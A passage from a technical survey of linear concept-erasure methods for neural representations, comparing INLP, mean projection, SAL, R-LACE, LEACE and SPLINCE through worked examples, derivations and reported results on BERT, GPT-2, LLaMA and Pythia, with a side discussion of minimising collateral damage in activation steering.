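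In the experiment on GloVe, however, deleting one direction had no effect on a linear classifier that had been perfectly accurate, while deleting two brought it down to 50.2%. Shao and colleagues do not explain this. A likely cause is that the vectors were not centred. For two balanced classes,

ΩΩᵀ = ½μμᵀ + ⅛δδᵀ

if one skips the centring. When μ is perpendicular to δ and more than half as long, the first singular vector is then the overall mean, which says nothing about gender, and δ comes second (own calculation).

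Shao and colleagues also compared SAL with INLP on tweets. The control concept was whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the target concept was whether its author wrote African American or Standard American English. The dataset infers the latter from the demographics of the author's neighbourhood. They varied the correlation between the two concepts. At its strongest, 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English. Before any edit, sentiment accuracy was 72%, and the share of positive tweets classified correctly differed by 40 points between the two groups. INLP reduced this gap to 1 point, but accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing. SAL with two directions reduced the gap to 18 points and kept accuracy at 72%.

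When only 5,000 of the 100,000 training tweets had a label for the target concept, INLP's accuracy was between 57% and 59% at every level of correlation, while SAL's stayed between 71% and 76%. Shao and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether INLP's small gaps in this setting reflect accurate removal or a corrupted representation. SAL took 0.37 seconds to compute its directions, compared with 100 minutes for INLP.

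### The mean difference

The simplest alternative is to delete the direction between the two class means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues called this method mean projection and compared it with INLP in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. In the two-dimensional example, it has a displacement of 7.4 and leaves no mean difference (own calculation), so it achieves linear guardedness by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues.

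On the GloVe word lists, one mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to reach the same level. With neutral words as a third class, projecting out two mean directions reduced accuracy to about 34%, roughly chance, and INLP needed 12 rounds to do the same. A small neural network could still predict gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP.

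Mean projection also changed the rest of the space less than INLP did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after each edit. Mean projection replaced 8 of the 120 neighbours, while INLP replaced 43. For 22 given names, mean projection replaced 24 of the 66 neighbours and INLP replaced 56, and most of INLP's replacements were not regularly spelled names.

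INLP did raise the vectors' score on SimLex-999, a test of how well distances between vectors match human judgements of similarity, but the improvement seems to come from having fewer dimensions. It is therefore not evidence that INLP removes subtler forms of gender bias. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds, and most of the increase came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when a linear classifier could hardly detect gender any more. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore tried deleting random directions, chosen with a preference for those of high variance. Deleting 35 of them gave an average correlation of 0.447 without targeting gender. One mean projection followed by 34 random deletions gave 0.478, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50 that includes INLP's score.

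The mean is sensitive to outliers, as in the earlier example of a class with a tenth of its members at −9. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose the Tukey median as a more robust centre. It is a point with as many data points as possible on every side of it. They prove that after the direction between two Tukey medians is deleted, every linear classifier must make at least a certain number of errors, and that no single projection can guarantee many more. This guarantee is weak, amounting to 25 errors among 15,000 words when there are 7,500 words per class in 300 dimensions (own calculation). They did not test the method, because Tukey medians take a lot of computation in high dimensions.

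### Classifier weights, one round after another

INLP, the method of *Null It Out*, starts from a trained classifier instead of class means. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the target concept.
2. Project all representations onto the hyperplane perpendicular to its weight vector, so that this classifier gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and repeat until none does better than the majority rate.

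Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions for a binary concept. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. They trained each classifier on a single randomly chosen occupation, to hide gender within occupations as well. Occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gender gap in recognition rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions encode gender.

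The two-dimensional example suggests a different reason for the many rounds. A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, here (2/9, 1). Dividing by the variance helps prediction by giving less weight to a noisy coordinate, but it also turns the weight vector away from δ. Deleting that vector's direction changes the representations little and leaves most of the mean difference in place. The table compares the options, with probe accuracies that assume normally distributed classes with equal covariance matrices (own calculations).

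| Deleted direction | Displacement | Mean difference left | Share of squared mean difference left | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (2, 1) | 100% | 77% |
| Top component, (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 1) | 20% | 72% |
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 7.4 | (0, 0) | 0% | 50% |
| Classifier weights, (2/9, 1) | 1.38 | (1.69, −0.38) | 60% | 62% |
| Classifier weights, two rounds | 10 | (0, 0) | 0% | 50% |

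Deleting the classifier's weight direction lowers probe accuracy by 15 points with a small edit. But most of the remaining information about the concept lies along the first coordinate, where the variance is high, and a new classifier can still use it. The second round deletes the only dimension left, so every vector ends up at the overall mean.

In more dimensions too, INLP with least-squares classifiers makes the class means equal after exactly m rounds, where m is the number of different variances among the principal components along which the means differ (own calculation). The weight vector in round k is a linear combination of Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ and so on up to Σ⁻ᵏδ, and reconstructing δ takes m of these weight vectors. If all variances are equal, one round is enough. If all d variances differ and δ has a component along every principal component, the means become equal only once INLP has removed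 the entire representation.

In practice, accuracy approaches chance much earlier, because the remaining mean difference becomes small relative to the variance. The number of rounds also depends on how one trains the classifiers. A strong penalty on large weights turns the least-squares solution towards δ (own calculation). Different settings may therefore explain why INLP needed 14 rounds on GloVe in one paper and had not reached chance after 20 in another. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a nonlinear one so that repeated edits do not reduce the number of dimensions that the vectors span and eventually shrink every vector to zero.

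Haghighatkhah and colleagues give a geometric explanation for support vector machines, the classifiers that INLP often uses. Such a classifier maximises the gap between the classes, so its weights depend only on the points near the edge of each class. Deleting the weight vector guarantees only that every later linear classifier will misclassify at least one point. If most points lie far from these edges and the bulk of each class is in a different place, the next classifier can still be very accurate.

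### Searching for the worst direction

R-LACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looks for the projection that maximises the lowest loss a new classifier can reach. It alternates between improving the classifier and changing the projection to make the classifier worse. Projections of a fixed rank are awkward to optimise over, because the average of two of them is generally not a projection, so R-LACE searches the larger set that includes all such averages.

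Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for linear regression the best direction to delete is Xᵀy, the covariance between the representations (the rows of X) and the label y, so no search is necessary. INLP instead begins with the regression weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. For two classes and centred data, Xᵀy is parallel to δ, so in the example Xᵀy points along (2, 1) and the regression weights point along (2/9, 1). By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, δ is also the best direction to delete for cross-entropy. Rank-one R-LACE should therefore find the same direction as mean projection if its optimisation succeeds, and so should SAL on centred data (own calculation).

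Every two-valued label has only one mean difference, so deleting one suitable direction is always enough to make it linearly guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues found that deleting one direction brought linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender from GloVe vectors down to almost 50%, and they contrasted this with the earlier claim that gender occupies many directions. Their result shows that the number of INLP rounds does not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies, but it is not evidence that gender is a particularly simple concept. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy.

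The test on biographies shows how much removing unnecessary directions harms occupation classification. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions with principal component analysis, applied each eraser and then retrained the occupation classifier. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap |
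|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing INLP's first direction barely changed gender accuracy. By the time INLP had hidden gender, it had removed a third of the dimensions and lowered occupation accuracy by seven points, though the gender gap was slightly smaller than after removing one direction with R-LACE. When BERT had first been fine-tuned to predict occupations, 100 rounds of INLP lowered occupation accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the damage depends on how strongly the representation is already organised around the control concept. Two versions of BERT trained adversarially against a gender classifier hid gender less well than INLP or R-LACE, and a new classifier still recognised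 it more than 99% of the time.

Mean projection had a less clear advantage on the biographies than on word vectors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a mean difference for each of the 28 occupations and deleted all 28 directions. With BERT, mean projection gave an occupation accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 74.7% for INLP, but it left a larger gender gap, 0.083 compared with 0.065.

R-LACE can also be applied directly to the pixels of photographs, which makes the effect of a projection visible. Ravfogel and colleagues took small greyscale portraits from CelebA and deleted one direction for each attribute. A linear classifier could then predict the attribute less than one percentage point better than always guessing the more common label. Erasing glasses put something like sunglasses on every face, and erasing smiles blurred the area around the mouth. This hides who originally wore glasses,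 although a viewer might say that the concept is now present in every picture.

Later methods keep parts of this approach. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also learns an orthogonal projection of fixed rank, but tries to match the classes' whole distributions. It adds a separate step to equalise the class means because the learned projection may not do so. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats R-LACE as a special case of a broader family of edits, which can also include several concepts and the relations between them.

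### What the two directions do in GPT-2

An informal experiment posted on an online forum compared the first directions found by INLP and R-LACE in GPT-2. The experimenter deleted each method's gender direction in turn, between the 23rd and 24th of GPT-2's 48 layers. With INLP's direction deleted, a new classifier could still distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women with 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and GPT-2's generated text hardly changed. Deleting R-LACE's direction reduced accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The experimenter found the same pattern for left-wing and right-wing politics.

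The cosine of the angle between the two directions was about 0.6. In the example, it is 0.63 between (2, 1) and (2/9, 1) (own calculation). The close match is a coincidence, but the same mechanism may apply. The classifier's direction separates the classes cleanly but involves only small differences, while R-LACE's direction includes large differences in coordinates that vary a lot. The later layers of GPT-2 apparently rely more on the large differences.

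Part of the effect may come from the size of the edit. In the example, deleting δ moves the vectors by a mean squared distance more than five times that from deleting the classifier weights, and an edit of that size could change a model's output whatever concept it targets. In GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model, R-LACE found a direction along which the activations were extremely large, and deleting it impaired the generated text on all subjects. The evidence on pronouns is also limited. For one prompt about a man called Ezra, the original model used "he" in all three completions, compared with two of three after the deletion and none after an edit that reversed the coordinate instead of deleting it. Deleting other directions of equal variance would show how much of the change is specific to gender.

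## Whitened and power-scaled directions

An orthogonal projection uses a single direction both to read the concept and to move the vectors. In the two-dimensional example, with Σ = diag(9, 1) and δ = (2, 1), no single direction worked well for both. Deleting the mean difference moved the vectors a long way, and deleting the classifier weights, (2/9, 1), left much of the concept behind. LEACE uses both directions, moving vectors along the mean difference and using the classifier weights to determine how far.

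### LEACE for two classes

Linear guardedness fixes the removal direction at u = δ. The displacement of the rank-one edit is then

D(v) = ‖δ‖² (vᵀΣv) / (v·δ)²,

and only v remains to be chosen. Assume that Σ is invertible, and write v·δ as the inner product of Σ^(1/2)v and Σ^(−1/2)δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(v·δ)² ≤ (vᵀΣv)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

with equality exactly when Σ^(1/2)v is a multiple of Σ^(−1/2)δ, which means that v is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. The smallest possible displacement is therefore ‖δ‖²/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). In the example this is 5/(13/9) = 3.46, less than half the displacement of mean projection (own calculation). Belrose and colleagues proved that no other affine map that matches the class means does better, whatever its rank.

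The same edit has a reading in terms of regression. Let ẑ be the least-squares prediction of the label z from x, let π be the share of women, and let R² be the share of the label's variance that the prediction explains. Then LEACE is

x′ = x − δ(ẑ − π)/R²

A biography that the regression rates as average does not move, and all others move along δ in proportion to how female or male the regression rates them. The movement is divided by R² because the average predictions for women and men differ by only R², while the edit has to close the whole gap δ between their means. When a concept is hard to predict from the vectors, R² is small and individual vectors have to move far. In the example, with equally large classes, R² is 0.36.

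If the label of every input is known, the edit can use it instead of a prediction. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE. It shifts all representations in a class by the same vector, so that the class mean equals the overall mean. The mean squared distance moved is π(1 − π)‖δ‖², or 1.25 in the example. For LEACE it is 1/R² times as large (own calculation). But someone who wants to hide gender from a deployed classifier usually doesn't have gender labels for the new inputs.

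For any number of classes, let Ω be the covariance between representations and labels that SAL decomposes, let W be the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), and let ⁺ denote the pseudoinverse. The general formula is

x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ), with Q = (WΩ)(WΩ)⁺.

From right to left, the formula centres the vector, whitens it, keeps only the part that covaries with the labels, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from x. Q is an orthogonal projection in whitened coordinates. With two classes, it projects onto Σ^(−1/2)δ, and W⁺, which is Σ^(1/2), maps this vector back to δ. The name "whitened direction" is therefore slightly misleading, because whitening changes how LEACE measures the concept, but the vectors still move along δ, as they do in mean projection.

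### The exponent p

Mean projection and LEACE are two members of the family v = Σ^(−p)δ, at p = 0 and p = 1. With δᵢ for the component of δ along the i-th principal component,

v·δ = Σᵢ sᵢ^(−p) δᵢ².

This is positive for every p, so the edit is always defined, and because u = δ throughout, every member matches the class means. The displacement is

D(p) = ‖δ‖² · [Σᵢ sᵢ^(1−2p) δᵢ²] / [Σᵢ sᵢ^(−p) δᵢ²]².

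The table gives four members for the example, with μ = 0 and t = x₁ − 2x₂ (own calculations).

| p | Readout direction v | Edited vector | Displacement | Total variance after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean projection) | (2, 1) | t · (1, −2)/5 | 7.40 | 2.60 |
| 1/2 | (2/3, 1) | t · (3, −2)/7 | 4.59 | 3.45 |
| 1 (LEACE) | (2/9, 1) | t · (9, −2)/13 | 3.46 | 6.54 |
| 2 | (2/81, 1) | t · (81, −2)/85 | 4.57 | 11.81 |

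An edit at p = 1/2, halfway to whitening, achieves about 70% of the possible reduction in displacement. Displacement rises again beyond p = 1, approaching 5 as p grows, because the readout gives almost no weight to the first coordinate, which is noisy but contains some evidence. At p = 2, the edited data have a larger total variance than the original data.

Negative exponents give more weight to the high-variance directions instead. As p falls, v approaches the top principal component, (1, 0), and the displacement approaches 11.25 (own calculation). Moving every vector to the overall mean would give a smaller displacement, 10. So the top component is a bad readout here as well as a bad removal direction. The exponent makes no difference if δ is a principal component, or if the variance is the same along every component in which the means differ, because v is then parallel to δ for every p.

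Replacing the overall covariance Σ with the within-class covariance leaves the direction Σ^(−p)δ unchanged at p = 1, but changes it for most other exponents (own calculation).

### Small variances and shrinkage

Σ has to be estimated, and inverting the estimate magnifies the errors in its smallest variances. At p = 1, the component of δ along a direction with variance 0.0001 is scaled up 10,000 times as much as the component along a direction with variance 1. If the sample understates the smaller variance by half, that direction's weight doubles.

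How much does this cost? Suppose that n independent, normally distributed vectors with a known mean serve to estimate a d × d covariance matrix, and that δ is known exactly. On new data, the expected displacement of LEACE is then

(n − 1)/(n − d)

times the minimum, for n greater than d (own calculation, from a standard result about estimated covariance matrices). With BERT's 768 dimensions, 10,000 texts give a factor of 1.08, and 1,000 texts give 4.3. For a model with 5,376 dimensions, 10,000 texts give 2.2. Mean projection inverts nothing and pays no such penalty. An advantage as large as the one in the example, 7.4 against 3.46, would disappear at roughly 1.9 texts per dimension.

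The usual statistical remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_γ = (1 − γ)Σ + γ s̄ I,

where s̄ is the average variance and γ lies between 0 and 1. The readout Σ_γ⁻¹δ is that of LEACE at γ = 0 and that of mean projection at γ = 1. In the example, γ = 0.1 raises the displacement only from 3.46 to 3.58 (own calculation). And since shrinkage alters v but not u, the class means of the fitting data still coincide exactly, whatever γ is.

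A smaller exponent also limits the weight that the inverse gives to low-variance directions. If a direction has variance 0.0001 and the average variance is 1, its weight relative to a direction of average variance is 10,000 at p = 1, 100 at p = 1/2, and about 10 at p = 1 with shrinkage γ = 0.1 (own calculation). Between two directions with large variances, light shrinkage keeps nearly the full ratio of weights at p = 1, while p = 1/2 reduces it to its square root. Shrinkage therefore seems the better choice if the only concern is noise in the small variances.

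### Edits with the same removal direction keep the same information

Each edited vector in the table is a fixed vector multiplied by the same number, t = x₁ − 2x₂, so any one of the four determines the other three.

This is true in general. Let P and P* be two projections with the same kernel, and centre the data so that μ = 0. For any x, the vector x − P*x lies in the kernel of P*, because P*(x − P*x) = P*x − P*x = 0. It therefore lies in the kernel of P too, so P(x − P*x) = 0, and

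Px = P(P*x).

Applying P to P*x gives Px, and by the same argument, applying P* to Px gives P*x. Each edited vector can therefore be computed from the other, so both preserve exactly the same information about x.

For a linear probe with weights w, the identity gives w·Px = (Pᵀw)·P*x, so a probe with weights Pᵀw on the second set of edited vectors gives every input the same score that w gives it on the first. The same predictions are available from both sets, and the lowest loss is therefore the same. Holstege and colleagues derive their result on retrained classifiers from this, and they also confirmed it in an experiment. The argument extends to nonlinear probes. For any probe f, applying P and then f to the second set gives the same outputs as applying f to the first (own calculation). Mean projection and LEACE must therefore show the same leakage and the same control accuracy when tested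 with the best possible nonlinear probe. Any measured difference comes from how the probes were trained.

A penalty on large weights is one such source. To recover t from the edited vector in the example, a probe needs weights of length 2.24 at p = 0, 1.41 at p = 1 and 1.05 at p = 2 (own calculation). The surviving information is therefore easiest for a penalised probe to use at p = 2, although that edit moves the vectors further than LEACE does. The exponent with the smallest displacement can thus differ from the one with the highest penalised control accuracy.

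### Frozen layers in BERT

If a network's later layers are frozen, they can't adapt to a new readout. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with LEACE on BERT, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. The erasure hardly harmed word prediction until layer 8 and harmed it most at layer 11. INLP, which deleted far more dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6. Linear probes predict parts of speech best from layers before layer 11.

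Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) give the fullest comparison in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They ran the whole procedure, including both controls, on three properties with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. INLP used 779 projections for grammatical dependencies, 765 for fine part-of-speech tags and 240 for coarse ones. The other two methods used one per class, or 41, 45 and 12 respectively. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit.

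| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | INLP, true labels added | Mean projection, true labels added | LEACE, true labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 | 92.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. Deleting 779 random directions left an accuracy of 4.7%, lower than the 8.7% after deleting dependencies, and the result for fine tags was similar. Deleting 12 to 45 random directions never lowered accuracy by more than half a point, which suggests that the losses under mean projection and LEACE came from erasing the properties. These losses were also concentrated where expected. Under both methods, accuracy on determiners fell from 88% to 21% and accuracy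 on verbs did not change, whereas INLP lowered accuracy on verbs by about 10 points.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues call mean projection and LEACE highly comparable and recommend starting with mean projection because it needs less computation. That is reasonable advice for detecting an effect, but not for measuring its size. Erasing dependencies lowered performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, and for coarse tags the losses were 7.3 and 3.9. The differences between each class mean and the mean of the rest span the same subspace that LEACE removes (own calculation), so if the two edits were fitted to the same data, they deleted the same information. On that assumption, half of the apparent effect of dependencies under mean projection came from the choice of v. The 7.3-point loss with LEACE is not a clean measure of how much BERT relies on dependencies either, because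 LEACE minimises displacement rather than the disturbance to later layers, and another readout might cause a smaller loss.

The rest of their data fit this explanation. A newly trained linear probe identified dependencies with 14.33% accuracy after either edit. When the experimenters added the true labels and fine-tuned the final prediction layer, the two methods never differed by more than 0.2 points.

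### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept from one layer leaves later layers free to compute it again. In concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues erase it from the input to every layer. They can't fit all the erasers on the unedited network and then switch them on together, because each edit changes the distribution of vectors further up. The procedure therefore runs from bottom to top:

1. Fit LEACE on the inputs to the first layer.
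2. Edit those inputs and pass them through the layer.
3. Fit LEACE on the resulting inputs to the next layer, and continue to the last.

They argue that doing this with INLP is hopeless because the accumulated damage would turn the output into gibberish. LEACE needs only running averages and covariances, so it doesn't have to store all the vectors, although caching them to avoid repeated computation took up to 500 GB.

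They scrubbed part-of-speech tags from seven language models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. They used an automatic tagger to label the text and fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens. As a control, they deleted the same number of random dimensions at each layer. They also compared against SAL with all its directions. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

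| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

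Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance. The random control supports the claim that the models rely on this information, though not necessarily how heavily. But three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a baseline that uses no grammar or context, which losing part-of-speech information can't by itself explain. The scrubbed models must have made confident wrong predictions, probably because their layers received inputs unlike any from training, so their loss overstates how much they depend on parts of speech.

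The comparison with SAL doesn't isolate the effect of whitening either. SAL reads the concept differently, but as implemented here it also lacks the constant term that preserves the mean activation, so it deletes part of that mean at every layer. Adding the constant term to SAL would separate the two effects.

At certain layers of some models, LEACE made the vectors grow until the computation overflowed. Its oblique projection can lengthen a centred vector, unlike an orthogonal projection. The remedy was to compare the total variance before and after the edit and, if it had risen, to blend LEACE's projection with the orthogonal one until the two totals were equal. The blend still matches the class means, because any weighted average of two matrices that send Ω to zero does too.

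In exact arithmetic, though, LEACE never raises the total variance of the data used to fit it. It lowers that variance by exactly the displacement, as in the example, where 10 − 3.46 = 6.54 (own calculation). If the safeguard was ever triggered, the likely cause was rounding errors or a cut-off for tiny variances, and shrinkage addresses the same weakness.

On the simpler task of hiding gender in the last layer of BERT, Belrose and colleagues plotted the accuracy of a newly trained gender classifier against how far each edit moved the representations. Only LEACE reduced accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. It reduced the correlation between the gender gap in recognition rates and the share of women in each occupation from 0.867 to 0.392.

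### Distances between documents

Search engines and clustering algorithms compare vectors by distance, with no trained layer to undo a change of scale. Two edits with the same removal direction give outputs related by an invertible map, but this map stretches some directions more than others, so the choice between the edits can change nearest neighbours and clusters.

Fan and colleagues tested LEACE on this kind of task. They pooled summaries of US Congress bills with newspaper articles, embedded the texts with ten models and sorted the embeddings into 21 clusters. Before the edit, the clusters partly reflected each text's source. Erasing the source with LEACE raised the clusters' agreement with the true policy topics for every model, by 0.10 to 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

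They also tried deleting the top principal component instead, which is a sensible guess at the unwanted direction in a mixed corpus. Among German and French summaries of Swiss court decisions, for instance, the top component separated the two languages almost perfectly. LEACE helped retrieval most where the top component accounted for a large share of the variance (r = 0.79). When δ lies along the top component, deleting that component and applying LEACE are the same edit (own calculation). This may be why the simpler method occasionally did slightly better than LEACE, mostly with one family of models. With other models, deleting the top component sometimes did worse than no edit.

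The two methods differed most on the retrieval benchmark where LEACE had preserved performance. Deleting the component learned from the original corpus drastically lowered performance on the benchmark's legal tasks. Deleting the top component displaces the representations more than any other orthogonal rank-one edit, so some damage elsewhere is not surprising. The results favour label-based directions over unlabelled ones, but Fan and colleagues did not include mean projection, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from whitening the readout.

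However, erasing the outlet with LEACE did not improve retrieval for English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a handful of texts. With so few texts per outlet, the class means are unreliable, and neither shrinkage nor a different exponent would correct an error in u.

### SPLINCE: choosing the readout to protect a task

LEACE minimises displacement without regard to how the representation will be used. If the user knows which control concept matters, they can choose v to protect it directly. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE to do this. It adds one condition to those of LEACE, that the edit must leave the covariance between the representation and the control label y unchanged.

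With a two-valued control concept, let η be the vector from one control class's mean to the other's, say from surgeons to nurses. The rank-one edit changes it to

η′ = η − δ (v·η)/(v·δ),

which equals η if and only if v is perpendicular to η. Among the readouts that satisfy this, the one with the least displacement is

v = Σ⁻¹(δ − cη), with c = (ηᵀΣ⁻¹δ)/(ηᵀΣ⁻¹η).

In whitened coordinates, this removes from the target direction the part it shares with the control direction. The displacement equals LEACE's displacement divided by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the cosine of the angle between δ and η after whitening (own calculation, a special case of the theorem of Holstege and colleagues).

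SPLINCE and LEACE coincide if ρ = 0. Holstege and colleagues note that being perpendicular before whitening is not enough for the two directions to meet this condition. At ρ = 0.9, SPLINCE's displacement is more than five times that of LEACE. At ρ = 1, SPLINCE's two conditions contradict each other, because the edit would have to both delete and preserve the same direction.

Suppose η = (1, 0) in the example. Mean projection turns it into (0.20, −0.40) and LEACE turns it into (0.69, −0.15). SPLINCE leaves it at (1, 0) by reading only the second coordinate, with a displacement of 5. This does not restore any information, because the removal direction is still δ. The gap between nurses and surgeons along the first coordinate stays at 1, but the variance along that coordinate rises from 9 to 13 (own calculation). Preserving the covariance keeps the average difference between occupations the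 same for a frozen classifier, but doesn't guarantee that the classifier is as accurate as before.

Holstege and colleagues therefore tested SPLINCE on classifiers retrained with a penalty on large weights and on language models whose final layer they left unchanged, since their theorem does not rule out an advantage in these cases. They compared it with LEACE and SAL, which have the same kernel as SPLINCE and differ only in the range. They report that SPLINCE did better on the occupational biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in resolving pronouns. In the classification experiments it improved fairness in a heavily imbalanced setting, and in language models it removed stereotypes while keeping correlated factual information. One example is grammatical gender, which a model needs for agreement between words even when it should not assume that a nurse is a woman.

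The protection covers only the labels that the user names. Each additional control label adds a direction to which v must be perpendicular, which increases the displacement or leaves it unchanged. The edit should also preserve the whole vector η, not just its norm. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out, preserving only the norm of the covariance with the task is in general a weaker condition. An edit could meet that condition and still rotate η, and a frozen classifier would then use the wrong direction to predict occupation.

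### Is displacement the right measure of harm?

The only argument for LEACE over mean projection is that it moves vectors less. Displacement weights all directions equally, which looks like a serious objection to LEACE.

But LEACE survives a change of measure surprisingly well. Suppose that the harm of moving x to x′ is (x′ − x)ᵀM(x′ − x), for some positive definite matrix M that makes certain directions more costly than others. For a rank-one edit with u = δ, the average harm is

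(δᵀMδ)(vᵀΣv)/(v·δ)².

All the vectors move along the same line whichever readout v is used, so M affects the harm only through the factor δᵀMδ. The best readout is therefore Σ⁻¹δ whatever M is (own calculation). Belrose and colleagues proved the general version for any number of classes. In the example, mean projection does 2.14 times as much harm as LEACE for every M.

The result depends on M being the same for every input, but moving along δ may harm some inputs more than others. For example, a large shift might do little harm to a biography that mentions no job, while a small shift might change the prediction for one that lies between two occupations. If m(x) is the amount of harm for input x, the best rank-one readout is Σ_m⁻¹δ, where Σ_m is the covariance matrix computed with each input weighted by m(x) (own calculation). None of the methods above uses this weighting. The theorem also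 doesn't cover harm that isn't quadratic, such as a predicted word that flips only past a threshold.

The choice of M does matter when the direction of movement is free. This is the situation in activation steering, which pushes a model's internal vectors towards some feature, such as a style or a willingness to refuse requests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the other features. For a unit vector h that becomes x,

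E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀM(x − h), with M = E[ffᵀ],

where f ranges over the directions of those features. Nobody has a complete list of features, so they estimate M by the second-moment matrix of activations on ordinary text, E[hhᵀ]. This resembles the covariance matrix but without subtracting the mean. A movement is then expensive along directions in which activations are usually large.

Their method, COAST, searches for the unit-length x that has a prescribed cosine with the target direction and does the least damage. In three dimensions, the permitted vectors form a circle of latitude on a sphere; in higher dimensions, they form a smaller sphere. COAST starts from a permitted vector and computes the direction in which damage falls fastest. It discards the part of that direction that would change the length or the cosine, moves a short way along the sphere, and repeats. If M is a multiple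 of the identity, the solution is to rotate h towards the target along the shortest path, known as Slerp.

For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as measured damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Stronger steering would increase any sensible measure of damage, including Euclidean distance, so these correlations are little evidence that the covariance weighting is the right one. The comparison with Slerp is more informative, because Slerp is the best method if equal changes do equal damage in every direction. Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST steered more successfully than Slerp while preserving the model's performance. Compared with adding a fixed vector to the activations, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy at equal steering success, and it added between 0.9% and 4% overhead to running the model.

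COAST's weighting can't simply replace the objective of an eraser. If the data are centred, M = Σ, and the unit-length requirement is dropped, the least damaging edit that sets the component along δ to zero is a rank-one edit with v = δ and u = Σ⁻¹δ, which is LEACE with its two directions exchanged (own calculation). This edit removes the chosen component from each vector, but it moves the vectors along the wrong direction for matching the class means. In the example, it leaves a mean difference of (1.23, −2.46), which is longer than the original, and a new linear probe is right 62% of the time. The first round of INLP leaves the same accuracy because both edits have the removal direction (2/9, 1).

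Researchers also disagree on which directions M should penalize most. Setting M = Σ, as COAST roughly does, penalizes a unit step along the example's first coordinate nine times as much as one along the second. The Mahalanobis norm, M = Σ⁻¹, which Belrose and colleagues also consider, penalizes it one ninth as much, on the view that a step is small if the data often vary that much in its direction. LEACE gives the same edit under both, but anyone designing an eraser that can move vectors in directions other than δ has to choose between them.

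## What remains after the class means are matched

LEACE and the other edits that achieve linear guardedness make the class means equal. Two classes with the same mean can still differ in how widely their members spread, and a nonlinear probe can use that difference.

### Equal means, different variances

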